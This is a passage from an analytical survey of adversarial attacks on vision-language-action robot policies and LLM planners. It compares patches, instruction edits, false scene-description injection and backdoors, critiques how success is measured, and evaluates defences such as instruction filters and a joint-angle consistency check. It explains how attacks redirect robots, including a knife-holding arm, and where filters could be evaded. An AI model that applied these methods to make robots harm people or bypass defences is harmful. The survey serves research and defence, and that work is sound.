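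The leader adapts during the run by reading the current image, so it can choose a different target if the arm or the person moves. In a test on ACT, pushing the actions in random directions caused violations in 10% of runs, pushing them in a fixed direction towards the person did so in 30%, and using the leader did so in 50%. If each rate comes from 20 runs, as in the main experiment, the leader succeeded only four more times than the fixed direction, which could be chance. One would still expect the leader to help when a person moves.

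The attack can also skip frames. Huang and colleagues compared four schedules on a single task with Baku. One changed every frame, one every second frame and one every third, while an adaptive schedule changed frames more often when the leader's strength output was higher. The adaptive schedule changed one frame in 3.05 on average and succeeded in every run, as did the schedule that changed every frame. The other two succeeded less often.

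This suggests that the choice of frames matters, but it doesn't show that the attacker has to watch the robot to choose them. The strength is usually high at the beginning of a task and low near the end, so a schedule set in advance, with many changes early and few later, might work just as well. Testing such a schedule would be the right control. One task is also too little evidence for a general claim.

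Huang and colleagues call both victims VLA models, but this is doubtful for ACT. The usual definition requires a model to take written instructions, and ACT in its original form takes only camera images and joint positions. Baku can take a written instruction, so it meets the definition. Neither policy has the large language-model backbone found in OpenVLA or π0, and both have between 10 million and 100 million parameters, compared with OpenVLA's seven billion. It is therefore unclear whether the leader would work as well against a larger model.

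In the physical experiment, Huang and colleagues applied the dense attack to recorded image sequences and replayed the resulting actions on a UR3 arm holding a knife. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed the knife at a nearby person and moved towards them. Because the actions were fixed before the replay, the experiment did not test whether the attacker could adapt to events during a run.

### False scene descriptions at set events

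Some robots use a language model as a planner. It reads the user's request and a written description of the scene, then writes a plan for other software to carry out. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) presents an attack on the scene description called Environment State-Text Injection (ESTI). It targets these planners, not VLA models.

The attacker chooses a goal before the run, such as making the robot pick up a tomato when the user asks for bread. They falsify existing entries about an object's properties, its position, what the robot can do with it, the stage of the task or the result of an earlier action. The false entries keep the normal format and must agree with one another. The attacker is not allowed to add a competing command or mention objects that don't exist.

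Some changes to the text are in place before the planner makes its first plan. Others take effect during the run at a set event, such as when the planner receives feedback on an action. Their timing depends on the robot's progress, but the attacker's goal and the rule for altering the text stay the same. The attack adapts very little, because the attacker cannot read a plan, see that the planner has ignored the false entry, and try a different entry.

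Liu and colleagues separately measured whether the plan adopted the attacker's goal and whether the robot achieved it. Both rates cover only tasks that the robot completed when it was not under attack. The table shows averages over three simulated environments.

| Planner | Plan adopted the attacker's goal | Robot achieved the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.1% | 46.4% |
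| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.0% | 47.8% |

The planners differed by 20 percentage points in how often they produced a plan for the attacker's goal, but by only two in how often the robot achieved it. A plan can fail because it omits a step, an object is out of reach or the robot lacks a suitable action. Scoring only the plans would have roughly doubled the number of attacks reported as successful. Studies of attacks on VLA models may also overstate success if they count wrong actions without checking where the object ends up.

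The false descriptions worked better than a plainly worded injected command, which achieved the attacker's goal in 34.6% of tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The size of that advantage is uncertain in one environment, VoxPoser, where the false descriptions succeeded in 16 of 38 tasks and the plain command in 13. Those 38 tasks, about a quarter of the total, are the ones this system completed without an attack.

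Liu and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on a humanoid robot, which left its route and walked towards a computer. A person had typed the scene description, so the demonstration does not show how an attacker would insert false information into that description through the robot's sensors.

### A push of five centimetres

Patches and false descriptions look less impressive compared with the effect of a small push. *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, November 2026) tested how well policies cope when an object moves during a task. It used ten tasks from LIBERO's Spatial and Object suites. When the gripper came within 10 cm of the target object, the simulator moved the object 5 cm to the side. A fixed procedure made sure the object stayed on the table and didn't hit anything else, but nobody optimised the direction to make the robot fail.

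With the displacement, π0-1B, a small replica of π0 that the researchers trained themselves, had a success rate of 9.5%. The researchers compare this with 83.2% without the displacement, but the comparison is inexact because the higher figure is the model's score on the whole Spatial suite. The model scored 95.2% on the easier Object suite, so its normal success rate on the ten tasks may be higher than 83.2% and the real drop larger.

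The result doesn't apply directly to the π0 that Physical Intelligence released, which may recover better. The replica averaged 80.2% on the four LIBERO suites, compared with 94.2% for the original, and used an image encoder that the researchers did not train further on robot data.

A policy can react slowly because it works from an image taken before the push and executes a chunk of actions before planning again. Dey and colleagues built an alternative, ARP-1B, in which a small network frequently updates the movements from new camera images while a larger language model runs more slowly. It succeeded in 51.5% of the same disturbed tasks. In a second test, the robot had to catch a rolling object whose direction changed by up to 100 degrees during the run. ARP-1B succeeded in 44.7% of attempts and π0-1B in 12.7%.

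An attacker who can touch the scene can make a policy like π0-1B fail without weights, queries, a printed pattern or a language model. They only have to watch the gripper and move the object when it gets close. The simulator's 10 cm trigger adapts the attack during the run, because the moment of the push depends on the arm's position. Moving the object by the same distance before the run starts would show how much of the damage comes from the timing.

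Someone who can push the bowl could also take it away or switch off the robot. A patch is more useful to an attacker who can't stay in the room or doesn't want to be seen interfering. The push is also untargeted, so it can't replace an attack that redirects the robot to a different task. But if an attack needs someone beside the table and only makes the task fail, its developers should compare it with moving the object by hand.

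### Attackers that respond to the robot

Run-time adaptation doesn't always require the victim's weights. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked simulated cars and drones whose controllers had learned to limit safety violations. The attacker starts with 20 recordings of safe behaviour and practises in a matching simulator. From these they build a substitute controller π̂, a model f that predicts the next observation, and a score ĉ that should be higher for observations unlike those in the safe recordings. At every control step, the attacker then looks for a small change δ to the sensor readings that maximises

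ĉ( f(oₜ, π̂(oₜ + δ)) )

The prediction starts from the true readings oₜ, because the altered readings affect what the controller does but not where the vehicle is. The attacker never queries the real controller during this search. The attack caused more safety violations than every other method with equally limited access in 12 of 15 test conditions. In seven of those, it also did more damage than attacks that could use the victim's own estimates of reward and safety cost. The attack still needs a way to change the sensor data live, and the controllers it targets are not VLA models.

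Pan and colleagues' attack on π0.5 is a closer example with a VLA victim. It calculates new image noise each time the model plans. Like ANNIE and Fan and colleagues' attack, it applies a fixed procedure to the current observation. None of the three keeps a record of what it has tried or changes its method when the robot recovers. An agent could do both, for example by switching from image noise to a false instruction after the noise failed. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Attacker*, trained a language model to attack software agents. It watches the victim's tool calls and decides at each turn whether to falsify a result.

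A simulator can pause while an attacking agent chooses its next action, but a real robot arm keeps moving. The LIBERO simulations in *RedVLA* run at 20 actions per second, so a Goal task of about 100 actions lasts five seconds and a Long task of 355 actions lasts about 18. An agent that needed three seconds to examine an image and choose a response could intervene only once in the shorter task. The agent could instead choose a simple rule before the run, such as pushing the bowl when the gripper is within 10 cm, and leave the timing to a faster program.

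## What the published results allow us to compare

SABER seems to be the only published attack on VLA models that clearly fits the definition of agentic, so general claims about agentic attacks are for now claims about SABER. Someone who thinks such attacks are a greater practical danger than patches and other attacks found without an agent could argue from four premises:

1. Agentic attacks need less access to the victim.
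2. They carry over better to new tasks and models.
3. People are less likely to notice them.
4. They do at least as much harm.

Wu and colleagues defend versions of the first three. They argue that watching a robot policy run is often an attacker's only way to learn about it, and that earlier attacks adapt poorly to new tasks and often need large edits or many queries.

Comparing SABER only with patches would be misleading, because SABER attacks through text instead of images and also uses an agent to search for attacks. Any advantage might come from using text rather than from the agent. Text attacks that use no agent, such as DAERT and the redirection search by Puthumanaillam and colleagues, help to show whether the agent makes a difference.

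### Access to the robot and to a model

An attacker needs enough access to change something at the robot, and enough access to some model to learn what to change.

| Attack | What the attacker changes at the robot | What the attacker needs to build the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SABER | The instruction | Rollouts of a VLA model, not necessarily the victim |
| DAERT | The instruction | Rollouts of a VLA model, not necessarily the victim |
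| Redirection search | The instruction | The victim's numerical actions for any image and instruction, and rollouts in the same scene |
| UADA patch | An object in the camera's view | The victim's weights, and recorded images with the correct actions |
| EDPA patch | An object in the camera's view | The victim's encoders, and the instruction |
| UPA-RFAS patch | An object in the camera's view | The weights of a similar open model |
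| DURA patch | An object in the camera's view | For the query-only version, the victim's numerical actions for any image and instruction |
| *RedVLA* | An ordinary object on the table | The gripper's path in earlier rollouts |

Text attacks and patches need different kinds of access at the robot, and neither kind provides the other. A text attack needs a way to change the instruction, such as control of the phone app that relays commands, while a patch needs someone who can put a sticker on the table, such as a cleaner.

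SABER needs less knowledge of the victim model than UADA or EDPA, but so do several attacks that don't use an agent. DAERT's requirements are about the same as SABER's, and *RedVLA* needs no weights either. SABER also differs less from UPA-RFAS than the terms "black-box" and "white-box" suggest. Wu and colleagues trained SABER on π0.5, whose weights are public, and chose not to use its gradients. In practice, both attackers would download an open model, but the UPA-RFAS attacker would then compute gradients, while the SABER attacker would run the model many times in a simulator.

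One of SABER's three agents needs more information than the others because its reward depends on collisions, joint-limit violations, excessive force and abnormally large actions. A simulator can report all of these, but a person watching a real arm could see only some of them.

The best argument for the first premise is that an attacker can change text remotely. One compromised server could alter the instructions for a hundred robots, whereas someone would have to place a physical patch near each robot. Any text attack has this advantage, not only an agentic one.

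Write access also creates a problem for the argument, because VLA models mostly don't refuse commands. An attacker who controls the instruction can usually command the harmful action directly, and needs SABER only if a person or a filter checks the text before the robot receives it. So the value of write access depends partly on the third premise, that nobody will notice the edit.

### Transfer of a procedure and of a finished object

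SABER has been shown to transfer to more models than most patches have. After training against π0.5 alone, its agent lowered the average success of five other models by 21.3 points. Patches have produced larger effects on fewer models. A UPA-RFAS patch built on OpenVLA lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success from 98.25% to 5.75%, although the two models are closely related. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) presents another patch designed to transfer.

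"Transfer" also means different things in these experiments. A patch built on one model transfers if the same pattern works on another. With SABER, the trained agent transfers, because it can write a new edit for each task. Wu and colleagues don't test whether an altered command that defeats π0.5 also defeats the other models. This matters mainly for an attacker who wants to send the same altered command to robots running different models, rather than run the agent again for each one.

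SABER's test tasks all came from the LIBERO suites it trained on, whereas DAERT's instructions reportedly also worked in other simulators. A text attack therefore doesn't need an agent to work on new tasks and models. SABER may still need fewer rollouts to attack them, but nobody has measured that.

### Whether anyone would notice

An operator could easily overlook SABER's smallest edits, which average 13 characters for the agent trained to cause task failure. A patch that fills 5% of the camera image, or an 18-centimetre print on a stand, is easier to notice. *TRAP* (2026) reports that its patch worked less well as more of it was covered, particularly at the centre, so an attacker can't simply hide a patch behind other objects.

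Stealth compares differently in other attacks, because it depends more on the attacker's goal and constraints than on whether an agent did the search. The redirection search changed only about 3.4 characters on average and had to preserve the meaning of the command. DURA's patches resemble ordinary pictures, and *RedVLA* uses real knives and bottles. By contrast, SABER's agent for prolonging rollouts edited 122 characters on average.

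Wu and colleagues point out that robot instructions are "typically short, structured, and easily inspected". They use this to explain why an attack must be small, but it also suggests that text may be a poor place to hide an attack. A program can check a command character by character against the one the user typed. It has no equally simple way to tell whether an unfamiliar object on a kitchen table is part of an attack, because unfamiliar objects appear there every day.

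None of these measurements covers how often people notice the attacks. A direct test would mix attacked and normal cases, show people either the instruction or the scene, and ask whether anything was wrong. It would also need to count false alarms, because someone who reports every typing error and every new object would catch most attacks but flag too many normal cases to be useful.

### Harm in incompatible units

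The headline results suggest at first that SABER is by far the weakest attack, but they measure different things.

| Attack | Headline result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| SABER | 20.6 points | Fall in task success, averaged over six models |
| DAERT | From 93.33% to 5.85% | Task success before and after the attack, apparently on π0 |
| UADA patch | 100% | OpenVLA's failed rollouts, including those that would have failed anyway |
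| DURA patch, queries only | 86.0% | OpenVLA's failed rollouts, including those that would have failed anyway |
| Redirection search | 97.5% | Attackable episodes in which the search made π0.5 complete the attacker's task and fail the original |
| TRACO, noise over the whole image | 75.9% | Rollouts on new layouts in which the robot completed the attacker's task |
| *RedVLA* | 95.5% | Trials on π0.5 in which at least one of up to ten object positions caused the chosen hazard |

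Even the two redirection results use different criteria. Puthumanaillam and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the user's task also fails, whereas *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* doesn't require this. The difference matters if the robot can achieve both goals, for example by putting the bowl on the plate as instructed and also turning on the stove. TRACO keeps whichever version of its perturbation succeeded most often on the known layouts. This slightly inflates its results on those layouts, so the table gives its result on new ones.

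SABER and EDPA both attacked π0 on the four LIBERO suites, which makes them the closest match across separate studies. SABER lowered success from 91.7% to 65.0%, a fall of 26.7 points. EDPA lowered it from 85.3% to 53.9%, a fall of 31.4 points. SABER's result comes from only 60 episodes, so the 4.7-point difference between the two falls is well within sampling error. A patch of random noise alone lowered success from 85.3% to 80.6%, so EDPA's optimised pattern accounts for only 26.7 of its 31.4 points. There is no equivalent figure for the effect of random changes in SABER's case.

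EDPA and SABER appear to do similar damage to π0, but their setups gave them different advantages. EDPA could use a separate patch for each camera, and SABER could change the task.

DAERT, which doesn't use an agent, lowered π0's success by 87.5 points, more than three times as much as SABER did, though some of DAERT's instructions also changed the task. These figures don't support the fourth premise. Perhaps a stronger agent would do better than SABER, but nobody has published such an attack.

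The amount of harm also depends on what happens when the attack succeeds. A bowl left on the table wastes a few seconds of the owner's time, while a robot carrying a knife could injure someone. A failure rate counts both outcomes equally. SABER's 33% increase in constraint violations can't be compared with *RedVLA*'s 95.5%, because SABER counts many small events per rollout, while *RedVLA* records whether one chosen hazard occurred.

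### One set of rollouts, four success rates

"Attack success rate" can refer to different quantities, and one benchmark uses it for opposite ones. *VLA-RISK*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, attacks images by writing misleading words on them and attacks instructions by making them impossible to carry out. For image attacks, the rate is the share of the robot's original success that the attack removes. For instruction attacks, it is the share that remains, because a robot that proceeds with an impossible command has made a mistake.

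One of SABER's results shows how much the definition matters. On the Long suite, X-VLA succeeded in nine of 15 episodes (60.0%) before the attack and seven of 15 (46.7%) after it.

| Definition | Calculation | "Attack success rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in success, as in SABER | 9/15 − 7/15 | 13.3 points |
| Share of original success lost, as in *VLA-RISK* for images | (9 − 7)/9 | 22.2% |
| Share of rollouts that failed, as in *AttackVLA* for patches | 1 − 7/15 | 53.3% |
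| Share of original success kept, as in *VLA-RISK* for instructions | 7/9 | 77.8% |

A fifth definition would count how many of the nine original successes turned into failures. SABER's training reward follows this rule, crediting the agent only if the robot succeeds with the original instruction and fails with the edited one. We can't calculate that rate from the published totals. If all seven successes under attack came from starting scenes where the robot had succeeded before, the attack caused two of the nine to fail, or 22%. If six came from scenes where it had failed before, the attack caused eight of the nine to fail, or 89%. Researchers could settle this by publishing the result of each pair of rollouts.

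*VLA-RISK* reports average attack success rates of 64.0% for instruction attacks and 38.9% for image attacks, but the two can't be compared directly. The instruction rate measures the share of the model's original task success that remains under attack, while the image rate measures the share that is lost. The paper's conclusion that instruction attacks are more damaging therefore doesn't follow from these averages. On OpenVLA's spatial tasks, for example, altered instructions lowered task success from 82.0% to 71.0%, for an attack score of 86.6%. Misleading words in the image lowered it from 82.0% to 39.0%, for a score of only 52.4%. Under the image formula, the instruction attack would score 13.4%.

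If both attacks are scored with the image formula, the ranking changes for all three simple manipulation tests with OpenVLA. It doesn't change for the tests that require the robot to interpret an indirect request, where OpenVLA lost more of its success to altered instructions than to image attacks. Two of the reported instruction scores for those tests also don't match the benchmark's own formula. The overall averages include driving tests, which use a third definition based on errors in the predicted route.

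### Three benchmarks with a common protocol

Benchmarks that run several attacks under the same conditions avoid some of these problems. *AttackVLA* tests three models, OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST, on the four LIBERO suites. It also includes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through the training data and triggers later. The table shows average results for five of its six attacks on finished models.

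| Attack | Input | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | Patch | Task fails | 100% | 39.45% | Not tested |
| UPA | Patch | Task fails | 94.15% | 43.55% | Not tested |
| TMA | Patch | Task fails | 100% | 54.65% | 24.75% |
| FreezeVLA | Image | Arm stays still | 95.40% | 73.32% | 59.80% |
| Gradient-optimised suffix | Text | Arm stays still | 79.05% | 6.92% | 0% |

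We can compare models within each row, and OpenVLA was the most vulnerable in every row. *AttackVLA* attributes this to the simple way OpenVLA divides actions into bins. We can't compare patches with text across the columns, because the two have different success criteria. For example, a suffix that never froze π0-FAST may still have made it fail its tasks.

The main results also omit how often the unattacked models fail. As a rough baseline, *AttackVLA*'s backdoored copies failed 22% to 25% of rollouts for π0-FAST and 39% to 43% for SpatialVLA when their triggers were absent. The TMA result on π0-FAST and the UADA and UPA results on SpatialVLA are about the same as these rates, so these patches may have done very little. But the poisoned training could have made the copies worse than the ordinary models, in which case the patches did somewhat more.

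The same problem affects the real-robot test. A Franka arm running π0-FAST failed in 42.5% of trials with a printed TMA patch. On the same arm, one kind of backdoored model failed 40% of the time without its trigger. *AttackVLA* cautions, in discussing its backdoor results, that a failure may come from the model's own limits.

In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) control more of the conditions but test a different kind of victim. Their 13 victims are vision-language models that answer questions about pictures of driving, grasping and other physical tasks, and none controls a robot in the experiment. Every victim gets the same 832 questions. The attacker prepares each altered question or picture once, without querying the victim, and each wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker.

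The models answered 32.9% of the questions incorrectly without an attack. Adding a misleading instruction to the text raised this error rate to 64.8%. The most effective image perturbation raised it to 54.6%, while a patch confined to a small region left it almost unchanged at 33.0%. One of the twelve methods was a control that blended the original picture with a picture of the wrong answer, without optimisation. It produced an error rate of 44.8%, higher than two of the optimised perturbations that cover larger areas.

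These results favour text over patches, but they are weak evidence about robots. The text attack put the wrong answer in writing, while the patch could change only a small part of the image. Lou and colleagues kept each method's own restrictions on what it may change, so the attacks weren't held to the same limits. The patch also had to transfer from general image models, whereas UPA-RFAS patches transfer from a related VLA model.

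None of the three benchmarks includes an agentic attack. *AttackVLA* appeared before SABER. *REDPHYS* uses an agent to choose a plausible wrong answer for each scene, but fixed methods then carry out the attacks. In *VLA-RISK*, GPT-5 proposes slightly altered instructions and a program keeps the most effective, but neither chooses among different kinds of step. No study seems to have run an agentic attack and an adversarial patch on the same models and tasks with the same budget. Li, Yin and colleagues list standardised evaluation among the open problems in VLA safety.

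### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair study would test every attack from the same starting scenes and publish, for each rollout, whether the original task failed, whether the robot completed the attacker's task and whether it did anything dangerous. Readers could then calculate any of the success rates above.

Researchers should also compare each optimised attack with a harmless control of the same size, such as a random-noise patch or a set of random edits. They should repeat the unattacked rollouts to measure ordinary variation.

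*BadVLA* (2025) builds such a control into its formula for backdoors:

ASR = min(1, (1 − S_t/Ŝ_t) · S_n/Ŝ_n)

S_t and S_n are the backdoored model's success rates with and without the trigger, and Ŝ_t and Ŝ_n are the baseline model's. The first factor measures how much worse the backdoored model does than the baseline when both see the trigger, so it excludes failures that the trigger object would cause without the backdoor. The second lowers the score if the backdoor damages normal behaviour. A patch doesn't change the model, so only the first factor is needed, with the harmless patch as the baseline. For EDPA on π0, this factor is 1 − 53.9/80.6, or 33%, compared with a failure rate of 46.1%.

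To isolate the agent's contribution, the study should include a random search with the same tools, feedback and number of rollouts as the agent. The researchers should test each finished attack on new random seeds and slightly different layouts, so that they don't count an attack that succeeded by chance as reliable.

A comparison would need more episodes than SABER's tests used. To have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing an attack that reduces task success to 70% from one that reduces it to 80%, a study would need about 290 independent episodes per attack.

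Text and images also lack a common unit for the size of a change. It isn't clear whether editing thirteen characters is a larger change than altering 5% of a picture. Researchers could set the limits by experiment, so that people notice the altered instruction and the patch equally often, and then compare the harm.

### Counting the attacker's costs

The published attacks require different kinds of effort. TRACO used about 50 rollouts and 89 minutes of computing per task for its noise attack on PI. The redirection search may use 128 attempts for one instruction in one scene. A patch built on recorded images needs no new rollouts, but it does require the images and the gradients. A single total would hide these differences, so a study should report rollouts, model queries, gradient steps and hours of human work separately.

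SABER uses most of its rollouts in training, before it attacks a new task. If the agent had trained on each of its 224 episodes once, with one clean rollout and four attacked ones per episode, it would have used 1,120 rollouts, about as many as nine redirection searches that use their full allowance. The real number depends on the group size and the number of passes through the episodes, which Wu and colleagues don't state in their main description of the experiment. The goals also differ, since SABER only has to make the robot fail.

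Rollouts take much less time and effort in a simulator than on a real arm. If each attempt took two minutes, including resetting the objects, 128 attempts would occupy a person for more than four hours. SABER avoids this work if its simulated training carries over to real robots. A patch also requires physical work, because someone must print it, enter the room and put it where the camera will see it.

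### Attacks outside research

The results discussed so far come from attacks researchers carried out on models in simulators or on robots set up for experiments. They show what is possible, but not how often anyone attacks a VLA robot in normal use. Liu, Guo and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks on robots and similar systems up to August 2026, but these are studies, not incidents. They warn that the number of papers on a type of attack measures research attention, not the probability of such an attack in practice.

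Without data on incidents, nobody can tell from these studies whether text or patches are more dangerous in practice. That depends partly on how many people can reach each input and have a reason to tamper with it. A robot in a locked factory that receives commands over a network may be more exposed to altered text, while a shop robot that takes instructions from a fixed list may be more exposed to objects that visitors leave in view.

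A lack of incident reports in the research literature would be poor evidence that attacks don't happen. VLA models often fail without any interference, so an operator who finds a bowl in the wrong place will probably blame the model. To tell an attack from an ordinary failure, the operator would need the exact text that reached the model and the camera images from the whole rollout.

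## Defences and the attacks each one stops

A program can examine the exact instruction and the camera images before the robot moves, and both would help an operator recognise an attack afterwards. Researchers have mostly built separate defences for text and for images, so each defence covers only one input. For example, a spelling corrector does not process images, and a patch detector that uses only image features gives the same score whatever the instruction is.

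### Cleaning the instruction

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five filters against their own redirection attack, which changes a few characters of the instruction so that the robot completes a different task. Each filter rewrites the instruction before π0.5 receives it. The table gives the results on LIBERO's Goal suite, where the robot can't infer the task from the picture.

| Filter | Share of normal success retained | Redirection success |
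|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.1% |
| Convert unusual Unicode characters to standard ones | 99.7% | 92.4% |
| Remove extra spaces | 99.4% | 83.7% |
| Remove punctuation | 98.6% | 58.3% |
| Correct the spelling | 96.9% | 31.8% |
| Replace the instruction with the nearest known command | 94.2% | 7.4% |

The paper's per-suite results list 97.9% for the undefended attack on the same model and suite, so differences of two or three percentage points may mean little.

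The spelling corrector has a vocabulary of words used in the scene's tasks. It replaces an unknown word with the closest vocabulary word if there is no tie and the two differ by at most one edit for short words or two for longer ones. This stops most of the attacks because they work mainly by misspelling the destination. Some still get through, for example when a symbol in the middle of a word splits it into fragments that the corrector can't match. The corrector can also introduce an error into an instruction that wasn't attacked, for example by changing "pan" to "pen" if its vocabulary contains "pen" but not "pan".

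The last filter doesn't repair the sentence. It compares the instruction τ with every command c on a fixed list and gives the robot the command with the highest score:

sim(τ, c) = ½ F1(τ, c) + ½ (1 − Lev(τ, c) / max(|τ|, |c|))

F1 measures how many words the two texts share, Lev is the number of character edits between them, and |τ| and |c| are their lengths. The policy receives only approved sentences, so an attack can succeed only by making the filter select the wrong one.

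The attack's rules make this defence hard to evade, because they also require the original command to be the closest match. The 7.4% of attacks that survive presumably exploit differences between how the attack and the defence measure closeness. An attacker who didn't have to preserve the command would have more ways to evade the defence.

### Inserted clauses and free-form requests

A spelling corrector does not remove an added clause if its words are all spelled correctly. A filter that replaces each instruction with the nearest approved command does remove the clause, but the clause can still affect which command the filter chooses.

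Suppose a user types "put the bowl on the stove beside the plate", and the list contains "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate". Both commands have six words, and all six appear in the user's sentence, so F1 is 0.8 for each. Deleting 17 characters turns the sentence into either command. The two commands therefore score the same, and where the bowl goes depends on their order in the list. If the user also misspelled "stove", the filter would select the plate command.

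The redirection attack could not exploit this weakness, because its rules forbid any mention of the attacker's destination. SABER has no such rule, and its clause tools can add another objective to the instruction. The filter tests did not include SABER, but judging from its tools, spelling correction should undo many of its character edits. It would usually leave synonyms such as "dish" and clauses in plain English unchanged. The nearest-command filter should stop most of SABER's short edits, but may choose the wrong command when a long insertion names other objects in the scene.

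A fixed list of commands barely limits a robot that does ten known jobs, but it removes most of the reason for using a VLA model in a robot meant to accept ordinary language. In an example from Puthumanaillam and colleagues, a user wants a mug placed beside a plate. If the list has no command for placing things side by side, the filter may choose the one for putting the mug on top of the plate, and the robot does the wrong job even though no one has attacked it. A request to grip the handle and pull shares hardly any words with "open the drawer", so a filter that counts shared words and letters could easily match it to a different command.

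The test used the benchmark's own instructions, not the varied requests of real users, so the 94.2% doesn't measure this drawback. Even the small loss is puzzling, because if the list contained those instructions word for word, each would match itself and success should hardly change.

A less restrictive design could ask the user to confirm the chosen command whenever the two best scores are close. This would handle the stove and the plate correctly, but it only helps if the user is not the attacker.

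### Comparing the picture with the joints

Many patches that work across tasks distort how the model perceives the robot's own arm. A UADA patch looks to the model like a second arm, while *VLA-Hijack* suppresses the features of the real one. A patch can't change the robot's proprioception, which is its measurement of its own position, because that comes from sensors in its joints. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) uses the measured joint angles to check the picture.

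The check uses the joint angles, a 3D model of the arm and the known position of the camera to calculate which cells of the image should contain the wrist and gripper. For every cell, it then measures whether the features from the vision-language-action model's visual encoder fit the typical features of the robot better than those of the background. Both sets of typical features come from 1,000 ordinary training images per LIBERO suite, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

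The program turns these measurements into weights wₖ that add up to 1, with the largest weights on the cells that look most like the robot. If dₖ is the distance from cell k to the nearest cell where the robot should be, the inconsistency score is

D = √( Σₖ wₖ dₖ² )

When all the weight lies on the real arm, D is zero. If a patch eight cells away receives 10% of the weight, D rises to √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5 cells. If D exceeds a set threshold, the program stops the encoder from using the cells that contribute most to D, a few at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the program reaches a limit.

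Jiahao Wang and colleagues tested the check on OpenVLA and π0. They report detection as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over the suites, AUROC was at least 0.974 for each of the eight attacks on OpenVLA and at least 0.950 for each of the four on π0.

Ordinary anomaly detection did as well as the joint check, or slightly better, against the three patches on π0. The joint check had its clearest advantage when the researchers added a realistic picture of a second robot arm, scoring 0.950 on π0 compared with 0.713 for the best of the other methods. This is because the second arm looks normal and is wrong only in appearing where the robot isn't.

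Masking the suspicious cells restored most of the lost performance. With a UADA patch in view, OpenVLA's average success rate rose from 0% to 64%, compared with 68% without an attack. Under *VLA-Hijack*, π0's rate rose from 21% to 89%, compared with 92% without an attack. In a test on a real WidowX arm, the robot put a toy duck into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a UPA patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence. The check detected the patch in every attacked trial.

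OpenVLA's false-alarm rate on clean simulated images was 1.7%. Because OpenVLA processes a new image for every action, a task of 100 actions would produce nearly two false alarms on average. These do no harm when the defence responds by ignoring a few cells, and OpenVLA's average success rate without an attack stayed at 68%. False alarms would be a nuisance if each one stopped the robot.

The method also depends on an accurate camera position. In simulation, turning the camera by five degrees was enough for the check to distinguish most shifted images from normal ones. An operator would want to know that the camera had moved, but couldn't tell from the alarm whether the cause was that or an adversarial patch.

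The check is designed for attacks that disturb the model's perception of the robot. Jiahao Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch could make the model misperceive an object while leaving the arm's appearance intact. Hiding the bowl from the model would also ruin the task, and a patch such as OAPA, which makes the robot mishandle a particular object, might do that without raising the score. The check can't detect an altered instruction, because the picture and the joint angles still agree.

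### Training the encoder to resist patches

Xu and colleagues developed a defence together with their EDPA attack. It retrains only the visual encoder, so that an image with a patch produces nearly the same features as the image without one. If V₀ is the original encoder, V the retrained one, o an image and δ a patch, the training minimises the average of

½ ‖V(o) − V₀(o)‖² + ½ ‖V(o ⊕ δ) − V₀(o)‖²

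The first term preserves the features of clean images, so the rest of the VLA model can stay unchanged. The second pulls the features of patched images towards the clean ones. Training alternates between strengthening the patch against the current encoder and adjusting the encoder. The patch also restarts from random pixels every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder doesn't learn to resist only one pattern.

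The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |

The retrained encoder almost eliminates the harm from random noise, but the failure rate is still 38.6 percentage points higher with EDPA patches than with noise. Protection also varies widely between suites. The robot failed 39.4% of rollouts with an EDPA patch on Spatial and 91.2% on Long, where it fails about half the time even without a patch. The defence also helps against UPA and UADA, even though the training used only EDPA patches.

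On these figures, the joint check protects OpenVLA better, with a 38% failure rate under EDPA. The comparison is rough because Jiahao Wang and colleagues built their patches on the Spatial suite alone and used them on all four suites. The two defences could work together, but retraining the encoder changes the features that the check relies on, so anyone combining them would have to measure the typical robot and background features again.

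Attackers can also interfere with the camera itself. *Phantom Menace* (2026), which studies sensor attacks that use methods such as projected light and lasers, likewise proposes training as a defence. The joint check was tested against patches and the picture of a second arm, but not against this kind of interference.

Jiahao Wang and colleagues describe two further defences for images. SARF retrains the visual encoder to correct the attention that a patch diverts. CertVLA repeatedly masks parts of the image and compares the resulting actions. This gives certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that holds for every attack within stated limits. However, CertVLA has to run the VLA model several times for each decision, which is a serious drawback for a robot that must react quickly.

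### Retraining on adversarial instructions

Text filters restrict which instructions reach the policy, whereas Srikanth and colleagues widen the range of wording it can follow by retraining it on instructions that Q-DIG found. The method needs no new demonstrations. Each task has 50 recordings of the correct movements, which they divide among nine instructions, the original and one for each of Q-DIG's eight styles, so each instruction is paired with five or six recordings. The policy learns that several differently worded instructions can refer to the same task.

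Srikanth and colleagues report that this method improved the policy's success on instructions it had not been trained on, both in simulation and on a real arm. The method suits a robot that takes free-form requests much better than a fixed list does.

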